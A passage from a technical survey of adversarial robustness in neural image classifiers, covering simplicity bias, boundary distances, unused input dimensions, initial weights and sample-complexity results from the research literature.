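With 100 clusters, the learned margin is one seventh of what the class separation allows, whether the input has 3,072 or 150,528 coordinates. The perturbation is seven times longer in l2 at the higher dimension but the same size per pixel. Its relative size falls only if the number of clusters rises with the input dimension.

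The classifier with a neuron for each cluster does much better if its activation function is also changed. Min and Vidal replace the ReLU by

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1),

which reduces a neuron's response when the input is at a wide angle to its weights. Suppose an attacker spreads a perturbation of length r equally over M clusters of the other class, so that each direction receives r/√M. With ordinary ReLUs (p = 1) the M responses add up to r√M, which grows with the number of clusters. With p = 2 they add up to r², whatever M is, and with p = 3 they add up to less still. Spreading the perturbation no longer helps, and the attacker has to move halfway to another cluster. The critical length is √2/2, or 0.71, which is half the class separation.

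Min and Vidal study whether training finds this classifier. They start from very small weights, so neurons first turn towards certain directions and only later grow. At p = 1, every active training point pulls on a neuron with equal strength, so the neuron turns towards the class average. At p = 3 or more, points at a small angle to the neuron pull harder, so it turns towards a single cluster. Min and Vidal prove a preference of this kind for the early phase of training on data that consist only of the cluster means. They conjecture that training then ends close to the corresponding classifier.

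Their experiments support this. They trained networks of 2,000 neurons on 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions, with 6 clusters in one class and 4 in the other. The important neurons followed the two class averages at p = 1 and the ten cluster means at p = 3, and the p = 3 network was much more robust. The two critical lengths for this problem are 0.32 and 0.71.

Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, treating each digit as a natural cluster. Networks with larger p withstood l-infinity attacks better and were slightly more accurate on clean images. But their neurons didn't learn individual digits, so the cluster theory can't fully explain this. Min and Vidal found that the hidden features were more varied at larger p, and they suspect this is the cause.

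### Features of unequal margin

In the cluster data, all directions are equally easy to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when some features are simpler than others. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many linear pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone.

Their main dataset has 50 coordinates. In the simple coordinate, the positive class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the negative class between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them with a gap of only 0.2. In each of the other 49 coordinates, the classes occupy five alternating slabs, which takes four linear pieces to separate. Every coordinate is enough to predict the label perfectly. (Shah and colleagues rotate the data at random so that the coordinate axes give nothing away.)

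A classifier that averages the evidence from all the coordinates has a margin that grows like √d, because an attacker has to change a substantial share of them. The trained networks didn't learn one. Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates the networks relied on by replacing a coordinate's values with those from randomly chosen examples. Scrambling the simple coordinate reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all 49 slab coordinates changed neither performance nor the size of the outputs. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. A fully connected network ignored the slab coordinates even when there were 249 of them.

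When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs weren't too hard to learn. With the simple coordinate present, the networks relied on it alone even when it predicted the label only 95% of the time. Their error rate was then about 5%, although they could have classified every example correctly using any one of the other coordinates.

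A perturbation therefore only has to cross the gap in one coordinate, so the length it needs stays constant as d grows. One universal l2 perturbation that fooled the networks put 99.6% of its budget into the simple coordinate. The learned margin is smaller than the available margin by a factor of about √d, even though every extra coordinate carries information about the class.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result. In their theoretical dataset, the classes take the values −1 and +1 in the simple coordinate, while in the slab coordinate one class is at 0 and the other is at −1 or +1. The other coordinates are noise. After a few steps of gradient descent on a two-layer network, the weights on the simple coordinate are roughly √d times larger than those on the slab coordinate, which have barely moved from their initial values.

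The network loses little margin on this dataset. Using the simple coordinate alone gives a margin of 1, and the closest possible points of opposite classes are √5 apart, which allows a margin of half that distance, or 1.12. But Shah and colleagues state that the result also holds when the gap in the simple coordinate is much narrower. If that coordinate took the values −0.1 and +0.1, the network would learn a margin of 0.1 where 0.51 was available.

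*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined this *simplicity bias* and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

Shah and colleagues tested this on images by joining an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired zeros with cars, and the other paired ones with trucks. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50 and DenseNet121, used the digit and ignored the photograph, although GoogLeNet can tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. In a universal perturbation of DenseNet121, 99.3% of the budget went into the digit. The experiment shows which feature the networks use, but how much robustness they lose depends on how much the photographs could have added to the margin.

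On the synthetic data, adversarial training increased the margin of fully connected networks by making them combine several simple features when the data contained them. The networks still ignored all the complex features and didn't reach the largest possible margin. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained networks didn't help either, because they all relied on the same simple feature.

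### Distance to the boundary by direction

If a network uses only some features, its boundary should be close to the data in those directions and far in others. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured these distances in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), using a version of DeepFool that searches only within a chosen set of directions.

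Their synthetic data have 100 coordinates, again rotated at random. One coordinate gives the class, with a fixed positive value for one class and the same negative value for the other. The remaining 99 are Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. They trained a network with ten hidden layers of 500 neurons on 10,000 points and reached 100% test accuracy. They then measured the l2 distance to the boundary from 1,000 points:

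| Directions searched | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The informative one | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| All 99 uninformative ones | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 |
| 3 random ones orthogonal to the informative one | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 |
| 3 random ones from the whole space | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 |

The median distance is about five times longer in the uninformative directions than in the informative one, even when the attack can combine all 99 uninformative directions. When the attack can use only three of them, chosen at random, the distance is about 41 times longer. This network learned to ignore the noise fairly well, even though 99% of the dimensions are noise.

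The table doesn't establish whether the network learned the full margin. The paper places the classes at −5 and +5, which would put the midpoint 5 from each, but it describes the measured median of 2.50 as half the feature size of 5. The ratios between the rows are more informative than the absolute distances.

The last row shows why the choice of directions matters. For a flat boundary at distance 2.50, an attack restricted to three random directions out of 100 would need a perturbation of about 14. The measured value of 27.90 is twice that, but it comes from a single random choice of directions, which could easily have been unfavourable. Random axes mix the informative direction with the others, so measurements along them hide most of the difference between the informative direction and the rest.

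For real images, the informative directions aren't known in advance, so in 2020 Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided images into spatial frequencies. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had boundaries close to the images at low frequencies and far from them at high ones. On CIFAR-10 the distances were more even. They then swapped the low and high frequencies in the images and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet the short distances largely moved with the data to the high frequencies, so the architecture alone can't account for them.

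Adversarial training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet increased these distances most at high frequencies, even though the boundary there was already much further away than the size of the training perturbations. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of training, since small changes to the training points in some directions can make a network suddenly ignore other directions.

They also removed features directly by filtering the CIFAR-10 images to keep only the lowest quarter of the frequency components. A DenseNet-121 trained on the filtered images reached 89.67% test accuracy, and its boundary moved far from the images in the directions the filter had removed. A network already trained on the full images also became insensitive to those directions after a few more epochs of training on the filtered ones.

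## Added input dimensions that carry no class information

In the synthetic data of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 99 of the 100 coordinates were noise, and the network learned to ignore most of the noise. A network has more trouble learning to ignore a coordinate that never varies, because weight on it, unlike weight on a noisy coordinate, causes no errors during training. The weight does harm only when an attacker changes the coordinate.

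Adding constant coordinates doesn't change the distances between data points, so the class separation and the linear margin stay the same. A classifier could ignore the new coordinates and keep the same learned margin.

### Circles and planes in larger spaces

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, built two datasets of this kind. CIRCLES has 1,000 random training points on each of two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3. PLANES has training points on a regular grid on each of two parallel squares, which are 20 units wide and 2 units apart. All remaining coordinates are zero. In both datasets the best boundary is 1 unit from the data, whatever the input dimension d.

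On CIRCLES they trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons, repeating each setting 20 times. They attacked the networks in l2 with the fast gradient sign method and a 30-step version. Robustness fell steadily as the codimension rose, under both attacks and with two optimisers.

A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't have this problem. If an attacker changes the added coordinates, the squared distance to every training point grows by the same amount, so the nearest training point stays the same. The classifier's minimal perturbations are therefore identical at every d. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved how large they are. Suppose the best boundary is 1 from the data and every point of each class is within δ of a training point. An input moved by ε is then at most ε + δ from a training point of its own class and at least 2 − ε from the other class. It keeps its label as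 long as

ε < 1 − δ/2.

With 1,000 random points on the outer circle, δ is typically about 0.07, which guarantees a learned margin of about 0.96. Extra dimensions therefore don't make these data hard to classify robustly.

The guarantee is better evidence than the CIRCLES experiment, which tested the nearest-neighbour classifier only on adversarial examples made against the networks. On MNIST, the classifier kept 78% accuracy on l-infinity examples that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%, but an attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled it.

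Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute the networks' vulnerability to the number of directions perpendicular to the data, since each one gives an attacker another way to perturb an input. As evidence, they measured how many perturbations on CIRCLES came within 10° of the perpendicular directions. The last column of the table gives the share expected for a random direction.

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
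|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At high codimension almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a circle, so the last two rows give little information about the attack. The direction straight towards the other circle is also perpendicular, and at codimension 1 it is the only perpendicular direction. The angles therefore don't measure how much the attacks used the added coordinates.

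The number of input directions matters less than how strongly the network responds to them. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identifies a small subspace from a network's trained weights. Removing the part of each perturbation inside that subspace cut the attack's success rate from 28% to 9%, while removing the part inside a random subspace of the same size cut it only to 25%.

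### Adversarial training and sampling density

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell adversarially trained networks on the PLANES dataset with l2 perturbations of length up to 1. Attacks shorter than 1 still succeeded, and the length needed for an attack to succeed fell as the codimension rose.

Their explanation is based on volume. A robust network has to classify every point within ε of the planes correctly, but adversarial training covers only balls of radius ε around the training points. With 450 training points and ε = 1, their formula shows that the balls cover at most about 3.5/d of this region, which is 0.7% at d = 500. They repeated the experiment with 1,682 and 6,498 points, which raises the limit at d = 500 to 2.6% and 10%. The denser samples improved robustness, especially at low codimension. But even with 6,498 points, the adversarially trained networks were less robust than a nearest-neighbour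 classifier with 450.

They also proved that for flat classes like these with s intrinsic dimensions, a learner that is reliable only inside the balls needs at least 2^(s/2) times as many sample points as nearest neighbours does.

However, low coverage doesn't have to cause errors, because the two planes differ in a single coordinate. A network that used only that coordinate would classify the whole region correctly after training on very few points. The volume argument explains why adversarial training doesn't force a network to rely on that coordinate alone.

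A weak training attack may also be part of the cause. In a two-dimensional version of PLANES, the adversarially trained network had almost no loss gradient near the data. The attack used in training takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so it stopped short of the boundary. Attacks that ignore the gradient's size got further.

### Initial weights that training never corrects

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, traced the vulnerability of ordinarily trained networks to their initial weights. Their data lie in a linear subspace with s dimensions, which leaves g = d − s directions unused. The network has m hidden neurons and no biases:

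N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x).

Each output weight uᵢ stays at +1/√m or −1/√m. Gradient descent trains only the vectors wᵢ, whose coordinates start at random values with variance 1/d.

The gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in the data subspace. Training therefore never changes ŵᵢ, the part of wᵢ perpendicular to that subspace. ŵᵢ doesn't affect the output for any x in the subspace, because ŵᵢ·x is zero, but its random initial values do affect the output when a perturbation moves the input out of the subspace.

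The strength of this effect is easy to estimate. Each ŵᵢ has a squared length of about g/d. If k of the m neurons are active at x, the gradient of N in the unused directions is a sum of k such random vectors, each multiplied by ±1/√m. Its length is about

√(k/m · g/d).

With half the neurons active and almost all directions unused, this is 0.71.

Since the gradient may change on the way to the boundary, Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation explicitly. To flip a positive output, they add a multiple of the sum of ŵᵢ over the neurons with negative output weights, minus the sum over those with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. This step therefore raises the input to every neuron that pushes the output down and doesn't raise the input to any neuron that pushes it up. The label flips, with high probability, at a length of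 at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/g),

where k′ is the number of active neurons that push against the current label. The direction is the same for every input, apart from its sign.

The proof requires far more unused directions than neurons. At d = 3,072, it covers networks with at most 8 neurons. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proved that two-layer networks in a similar setting are almost linear in the unused directions, which supports using the gradient estimate.

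For an output of 5 and a gradient of 0.71, that estimate gives a perturbation of about 7, which is small compared with the length of an image with 3,072 coordinates and a root-mean-square value of 1, about 55. The proven bound is much looser, at about 226 when a quarter of the neurons are active and opposed to the label. Melamed and colleagues estimate that training effectively stops once outputs reach the order of log²(d), because the loss gradient shrinks as outputs rise.

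The length of this perturbation depends on the network's output, not directly on the distance between the classes. If the classes are less than about 7 apart, a perturbation that crosses the gap directly could be shorter. The untrained weights therefore reduce robustness the most when the available margin is large.

Adding more unused dimensions has a limited effect in l2. They enter the bound only through the factor √(d/g), which falls by 27%, from 1.41 at d = 2s to 1.03 at d = 20s, and can't go below 1. The effect is limited because an initial weight vector has a squared length of about 1 whatever d is, so adding unused dimensions only raises the share of it that lies in them, g/d, towards 1.

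### Two remedies

One remedy is to start with smaller weights. If each initial weight has standard deviation 1/(d√2) instead of the usual 1/√d, the gradient in the unused directions is at most 1/√d. Changing an output of 1 then takes a perturbation of length about √d, the length of a typical input.

The other is l2 regularisation, which adds a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Each training step then multiplies ŵᵢ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. After T steps, the gradient in the unused directions meets the same limit if

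(1 − ηλ)^T ≤ 1/√(2d).

For d = 784 and ηλ = 0.001, this takes about 3,700 steps.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in three-layer networks, using a sphere in 28 of 784 dimensions and MNIST reduced to its 32 main directions of variation but still presented as 784 pixels. Dividing the initial first-layer weights by a larger factor moved the boundary further away in the unused directions. Unrestricted attacks then needed longer perturbations, while attacks within the data subspace needed about the same length as before. This is strong evidence that the initial weights caused much of the vulnerability on these datasets, because the data and the available margin hadn't changed.

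The case for regularisation is less clear in larger networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay, a common form of l2 regularisation. Stronger decay compressed the networks' internal representations into fewer dimensions, where features interfere more. The paper argues that this interference can make networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

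Ordinary images also don't lie exactly in a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance. The other directions still have some variance, so training has some effect on the weights in those directions.

### Random offsets between clusters

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute that initial weights are the main cause. They argue that the implicit bias of gradient training makes every weight vector, in the limit, a combination of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a subspace, the limiting weights do too. The untrained part of the weights stays the same size while the trained part keeps growing, so the untrained part's share goes to zero.

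This is correct for infinitely long training. But Melamed and colleagues estimate that training effectively stops while the outputs are still small, so the initial weights can still matter in a real network.

Haldar and colleagues propose a different source of vulnerability, which persists in the limit. Their data form k clusters in s dimensions, embedded in a d-dimensional space, and the cluster means have length about √s. The researchers then shift each cluster by its own random offset, whose coordinates have variance τ². Points in a cluster share an offset and a label, so the offset helps to predict the label, and the network learns to use it.

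The attack adds up the parts of the offsets that lie in the unused directions, with a plus or minus sign for each cluster's label. Up to constant factors, the length it needs is at most

s / (c√(k·gτ²)) in l2 and s√(2 ln 2g) / (c·gτ) in l-infinity,

where c is the smaller class's share of the clusters.

In the l2 bound, the codimension g appears only in the product gτ², which is the average squared length of an offset's unused part. The theorem's assumptions keep this product bounded. With τ² = 1/d, for example, each offset has a total squared length of about 1, and gτ² = 1 − s/d. Increasing d from 2s to 20s raises gτ² from 0.5 to 0.95 and lowers the bound by 27%, as in the theorem for untrained weights. The table gives both bounds for s = 100, relative to their values at d = 200.

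| d | l2 bound | l-infinity bound |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 79% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 73% | 21% |
| 20,000 | 71% | 7% |

The l2 bound levels off, while the l-infinity bound goes to zero because the attack spreads the same length over more and more coordinates.

An l2 attacker may not need the unused directions. The corresponding bound for an attack within the data subspace is about √(s/2)/(c√k). For s = 100 and τ² = 1/d, this is roughly 14 times smaller than the bound for the unused directions. With τ² = s/d, the two are of the same order. Both are upper bounds, so either attack could be shorter in practice, but the bounds give no reason to expect unused dimensions to dominate in l2.

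The theorem's constants also make its conditions far too strict for any realistic dataset. For two clusters, the conditions as printed require gτ² to exceed about 2,870, but setting τ² = 1/d keeps it below 1. Haldar and colleagues note that multiplying τ by a constant can satisfy this condition. However, the larger offsets then conflict with another condition, that different clusters stay nearly orthogonal, unless s is above 40 million.

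### Simulations with clusters

To test the predicted trends, Haldar and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 2,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 points with s = 100, for a range of input dimensions. They recorded the attack size that reduced test accuracy to 10%. For l2 attacks restricted to the unused directions, this size fell as d rose and then levelled off. Without this restriction, the share of the attack that lay in the unused directions grew with d.

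This comes close to testing dimension at a fixed l2 margin. The squared distance between two cluster centres is about 2s + 2dτ², which doesn't change with d when τ² is 1/d or s/d. The offsets carry class information, but their total size stays constant as d grows.

The l-infinity results are harder to interpret because the available l-infinity margin was not fixed. The simulation places the s signal directions at random in the larger space, so the differences between clusters spread over more coordinates as d grows. The l-infinity attack within the data subspace also shrank towards zero, which Haldar and colleagues attribute to the random placement.

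In another simulation they kept d at 2,000 and raised s, and the networks became more robust. They attribute this to there being more information in the data subspace. But the cluster means have length about √s, so raising s also moved the clusters further apart. This larger margin could explain the result without any effect of codimension.

They also tried both remedies, dividing the initial weights by 100 or adding weight decay. Robustness improved slightly, but the unused directions remained about as vulnerable. The remedies worked for Melamed and colleagues because their data had no offsets. The network's weights in the unused directions then come only from initialization, so shrinking them removes the vulnerability. With offsets, the network learns new weights in those directions even if the initial ones are small. Both mechanisms can exist, and which matters more depends on whether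 the small variations in the data are related to the label.

### Images with a grey border

Haldar and colleagues then increased the dimension of real images without changing the distances between them. They surrounded each MNIST digit with a border of mid-grey pixels, P pixels wide. This adds

(28 + 2P)² − 28² = 4P² + 112P

dimensions. (The paper prints 4P² + 2P, which doesn't match its own example of 1,156 pixels at P = 3.) They trained a small convolutional network for 10 epochs at each size and repeated this 30 times.

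As the border widened, the l2 perturbation needed to reduce accuracy to a low level became smaller and then levelled off. Robustness to l-infinity attacks also fell, and the same happened on Fashion-MNIST.

The border is identical in every image, so the class separation and the linear margin stay the same in both l2 and l-infinity. A network that ignored the border would be as robust as before. The experiment therefore shows that a trained network can lose robustness when the input dimension grows, even if the available margin stays the same.

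It is less certain that the number of dimensions is the cause, because padding also changes other things. The table shows two of them for this network.

| Border width P | d | l2 length of the border | Inputs to the first fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 784 | 0 | 1,568 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 11.3 | 2,592 |
| 10 | 2,304 | 19.5 | 4,608 |

The border is a constant input, and at 10 pixels wide it has about twice the l2 norm of a typical MNIST digit, whose norm is about 9. For a neuron connected directly to the pixels, the border acts as an additional bias. Each border pixel is 0.5, so under plain gradient descent each border weight changes half as much as the bias. The combined contribution of the 1,520 border pixels therefore changes 380 times as fast as the bias. An attacker can shift this contribution by slightly lightening or darkening the whole border. The convolutional network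 shares weights across positions, so the factor of 380 doesn't apply exactly, but its fully connected layer also receives a large constant signal from the border.

That layer also has more weights at larger sizes, and standard initialisation makes each of them smaller. The part of the network that processes the digit therefore starts from different values but is trained for the same number of epochs.

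The theorem about offsets doesn't explain the padding results either. It applies only when each cluster has its own offset, whereas every padded image has the same border. The theorem's attack direction adds the border once for each positive cluster and subtracts it once for each negative cluster, so the border cancels completely when there are equal numbers of both.

The untrained-weights account fits somewhat better. If a fully connected network received these images, training could only raise or lower its border weights together, leaving them at their initial values in every other direction. But most directions in MNIST are already unused before padding. Haldar and colleagues estimate its intrinsic dimension at 13 to 38, depending on the method. With s = 38 and d = 784, the factor √(d/g) is 1.025, so padding could lower it by at most about 2.5%. Any larger fall would need another cause,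 such as the constant input or the change in the network.

Two comparisons could separate these explanations. A black border adds the same number of dimensions without a large constant input. Training on grey borders with smaller initial weights would show how much of the effect comes from weights that training never corrects.

### Resolution and recent measurements

For the larger photographs in ImageNet, Haldar and colleagues increased the input dimension by raising the resolution instead of padding the images. They trained ResNet18 networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained on larger pictures were more vulnerable to l-infinity attacks. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed, going from 29 to 31 by one method while the input dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200.

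This is weaker evidence about unused dimensions than the padding test. The largest pictures have 25 times as many coordinates as the smallest, so the l2 distance between two pictures can grow about fivefold. The extra coordinates also vary with the picture, as they did when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged images by repeating pixels. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that higher resolution made attacks easier. They left open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the networks themselves.

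*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimated how many directions networks leave unconstrained by measuring the dimension of their "perceptual manifolds". A perceptual manifold is the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. Among CIFAR-10 models, those with higher accuracy under l-infinity attack had lower-dimensional manifolds. Even for the most robust models, the estimated dimension was about 250 by one method and 150 by another, compared with about 10 and 24, respectively, for natural images. This fits the idea that networks are vulnerable where the data don't constrain them. However, it is a correlation between models that also differ in other ways, and all the CIFAR-10 models had the same number of input coordinates.

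## Sample count with Gaussian and well-separated classes

If networks are vulnerable where the training data leave them unconstrained, more data might make them more robust. For linear classifiers, one can calculate how much data this takes by comparing the boundary a learner finds with the most robust boundary, which is determined by the data distribution.

### Two Gaussian classes

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes with means θ* and −θ*, where θ* is an unknown vector of length √d and d is the input dimension. An example of class y = ±1 is yθ* plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. If every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, the best boundary is √d from each class mean in l2, and 1 from each in l-infinity for any d. The noise makes the classes overlap slightly, so they are not strictly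 separated.

"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" proves that one training example is usually enough to classify new examples with at most 1% error, provided that the noise's standard deviation σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), where d is the input dimension. The learner uses yx as its weight vector, where x is the example's input and y is its label, +1 or −1. For l-infinity attacks of size ε, averaging yx over the training examples works with about ε²√d of them, and every learning method needs at least about ε²√d / log d.

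The averaging learner's robust error, its error rate under attack, takes only a few steps to derive. Its weight vector is

ŵ = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

which equals θ* plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n per coordinate. On a new example, the score y(ŵ·x) has mean ŵ·θ* and standard deviation σ‖ŵ‖₂. By the linear formula, the best l-infinity attack lowers the score by ε‖ŵ‖₁. The robust error is therefore

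Φ(−(ŵ·θ* − ε‖ŵ‖₁) / (σ‖ŵ‖₂)).

If the entries of θ* are ±1 and d is large, ŵ·θ* is about d and ‖ŵ‖₂ is about √(d(1 + σ²/n)). Write ‖ŵ‖₁ as ad, where a is the average size of a weight. This gives

robust error ≈ Φ(−√d (1 − εa) / (σ√(1 + σ²/n))).

With unlimited data, a is 1, and with few examples it is about 0.8σ/√n. The l-infinity distance from a class mean to the learned boundary is 1/a. The random parts of the weights mostly cancel on an ordinary input but add up under attack, as they do in an untrained neuron.

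The table works this out for d = 10,000 and σ = 6.5.

| Examples n | Average weight a | Ordinary error | Robust error, ε = 0.25 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 1.0% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 2.71 | 0.0003% | 7.3% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.83 | near 0 | 0.01% | 28% |
| 20 | 1.42 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.6% |

Reaching a 1% error rate takes one example without an attack, six at ε = 0.25 and 19 at ε = 0.5. The proven constants are much looser. At ε = 0.25, the guarantee for averaging requires 400 examples and a σ of at most 0.31, although the formula shows that one example is enough at that noise level.

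The dependence on √d comes from letting the noise grow with the dimension. At d = 100 million and σ = 65, one example still gives an ordinary error of about 1%, but a classifier needs about 200 examples to withstand attacks of size 0.25. If σ stays at 6.5 instead, two examples are enough for the same attack, which is fewer than at d = 10,000. The number of examples needed for robustness is roughly proportional to ε²σ² and doesn't directly depend on d. More coordinates make ordinary classification easier, so a learner can tolerate more noise per coordinate and still need only one example, but they help less with l-infinity robustness.

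### Why no learner can do much better

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every learning method, including nonlinear ones. They draw θ* at random from a standard normal distribution and consider what the training examples reveal about it. Given those examples, the best estimate of θ* is

(n / (σ² + n)) · (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

If the attacker subtracts this estimate from each new positive example and adds it to each negative one, the two classes have the same distribution given the training data, and any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The attack is allowed if no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε. Each coordinate typically has size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d such values is about √(2 log d) times that, which is where the logarithm comes from.

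With little data, the estimate is close to zero, so a small perturbation can remove all the information about the class that is available to the learner. The same perturbation works on every example of a class and against every learning method.

A second model shows that the number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the distribution. Each class is a pattern of +1s and −1s, the two patterns are opposites, and each coordinate of an example matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. At d = 10,000, one example is again enough for 1% ordinary error if coordinates match at least 62% of the time. Linear classifiers again need about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to be robust to attacks comparable in size to τ. Attacks larger than 3τ cause an error rate of at least one sixth, however much data there is.

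A nonlinear classifier can be made robust with no extra examples. It rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 before applying the linear rule, which undoes any l-infinity perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is still enough.

### Training-set size on images

In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues tested whether image classifiers also need more data for robustness. They adversarially trained convolutional networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers). For each subset and attack size, they kept the best result from several training settings.

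Reaching a given accuracy took many more images under l-infinity attack than without an attack. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did. A wide residual network on CIFAR-10 fitted its training images almost perfectly under attack, but its test accuracy was about 87% on clean images and only 47% on attacked ones, which was the best published figure for attacked images at the time.

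Based on the second model, they also replaced the first layer of the MNIST network with fixed thresholds. The network then needed far fewer images to become robust. The same change made no clear difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not close to black or white.

These experiments support the prediction that robustness takes more data. They do not support the predicted √d scaling, because each dataset had a single input dimension and the datasets differ in much more than their dimension.

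### Classes with a robust linear boundary

In the Gaussian model, even the ideal classifier makes some errors, and it makes more under attack. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) rules out these errors by requiring that some linear classifier label every example correctly even under attacks of size r. The paper compares the ordinary loss, which is the share of new examples that a classifier gets wrong, with the robust loss, which also counts examples that lie within r of a point the classifier labels differently.

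Margin affects the ordinary loss through the ratio ρ of the data's l2 diameter to its linear margin. A standard result for the maximum-margin classifier bounds its expected ordinary loss by a constant times

ρ²/n,

which doesn't contain d. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that the robust loss can behave differently. For any ρ above 20, there are distributions with a diameter-to-margin ratio of at most ρ on which the expected robust loss is at least a constant times

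d/n.

This holds for every lp norm with p > 1, including l2 and l-infinity. The theorem as stated covers every learning algorithm, but its proof assumes that the algorithm returns a linear classifier.

Their construction uses d parallel line segments, each with a gap near its middle that separates negative examples below from positive ones above. Only one plane is r from all the examples, and it passes through the middle of every gap. To find it, a learner has to locate all d gaps precisely. With n examples, each segment gets about n/d, and the example closest to a gap is typically a fraction d/n of the segment away from it. The learned plane can therefore miss the middle of each gap by about that fraction, which brings a similar share of examples within r of the boundary. It still labels almost all of them correctly, because a plane can cross a segment anywhere in the gap without mislabeling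 that segment's examples.

In l2, the diameter of this dataset is about 7.8 times its linear margin at every d. So a higher dimension can increase the number of samples needed for robustness even when the margin is fixed, but only if the learner is meant to be robust across the entire margin.

The proof covers a narrower range of sample sizes than the theorem suggests. In the proof, the middle of each gap is within about 1/d³ of the middle of its segment. A plane through the middles of the segments, chosen without any data, therefore has an l2 robust loss of at most about 2/d³. A lower bound of order d/n can't exceed this loss, so it can hold for these distributions only when n is at least of order d⁴. For d = 100, that is 100 million examples, up to a constant factor, and both losses are tiny at that sample size.

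### A margin wider than the attack

The dependence on d disappears if the margin is sufficiently larger than the attack. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved this for a version of the perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts its weights whenever it makes a mistake. Their version goes through the training examples once, moving each by up to r in the worst direction for the current weights. If the moved example z gets the wrong label, the algorithm adds yz to the weights.

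The moved examples belong to two enlarged classes, which contain every point within r of the original ones. If there is still a gap between these enlarged classes, the usual perceptron argument limits the total number of adjustments. The expected robust loss is then at most a constant times

ρᵣ²/n,

where ρᵣ is the diameter-to-margin ratio of the enlarged classes. In l2, an attack of size r reduces a linear margin γ to γ − r and increases a diameter D to at most D + 2r. The table shows the effect for a margin of 1 and a diameter of 10.

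| Attack size r (l2) | Margin left | ρᵣ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 484 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 13,900 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.4 million |
| 1 | 0 | no bound |

Linear classifiers also have a general guarantee of about d/n, with or without an attack, because an attack doesn't change the effective number of parameters. Ignoring constants, the perceptron's bound is better than this guarantee for attacks up to 79% of the margin at d = 3,072, and up to 97% at d = 150,528. Dimension therefore matters mainly for attacks that are nearly as large as the margin.

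For l-infinity attacks, the bound may still depend on d. An l-infinity perturbation of size r can have an l2 length of r√d, so it can enlarge the classes much more than an l2 perturbation of size r. The ratio ρᵣ stays constant only if the diameter and the remaining margin also grow like √d.

This sample requirement differs from the one in earlier work on Gaussian classes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the earlier bounds give a gap between ordinary and robust learning only when the ideal classifier has a higher loss under attack. In their own setting, the ideal classifier has zero loss with or without an attack.

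### When more data widens the gap

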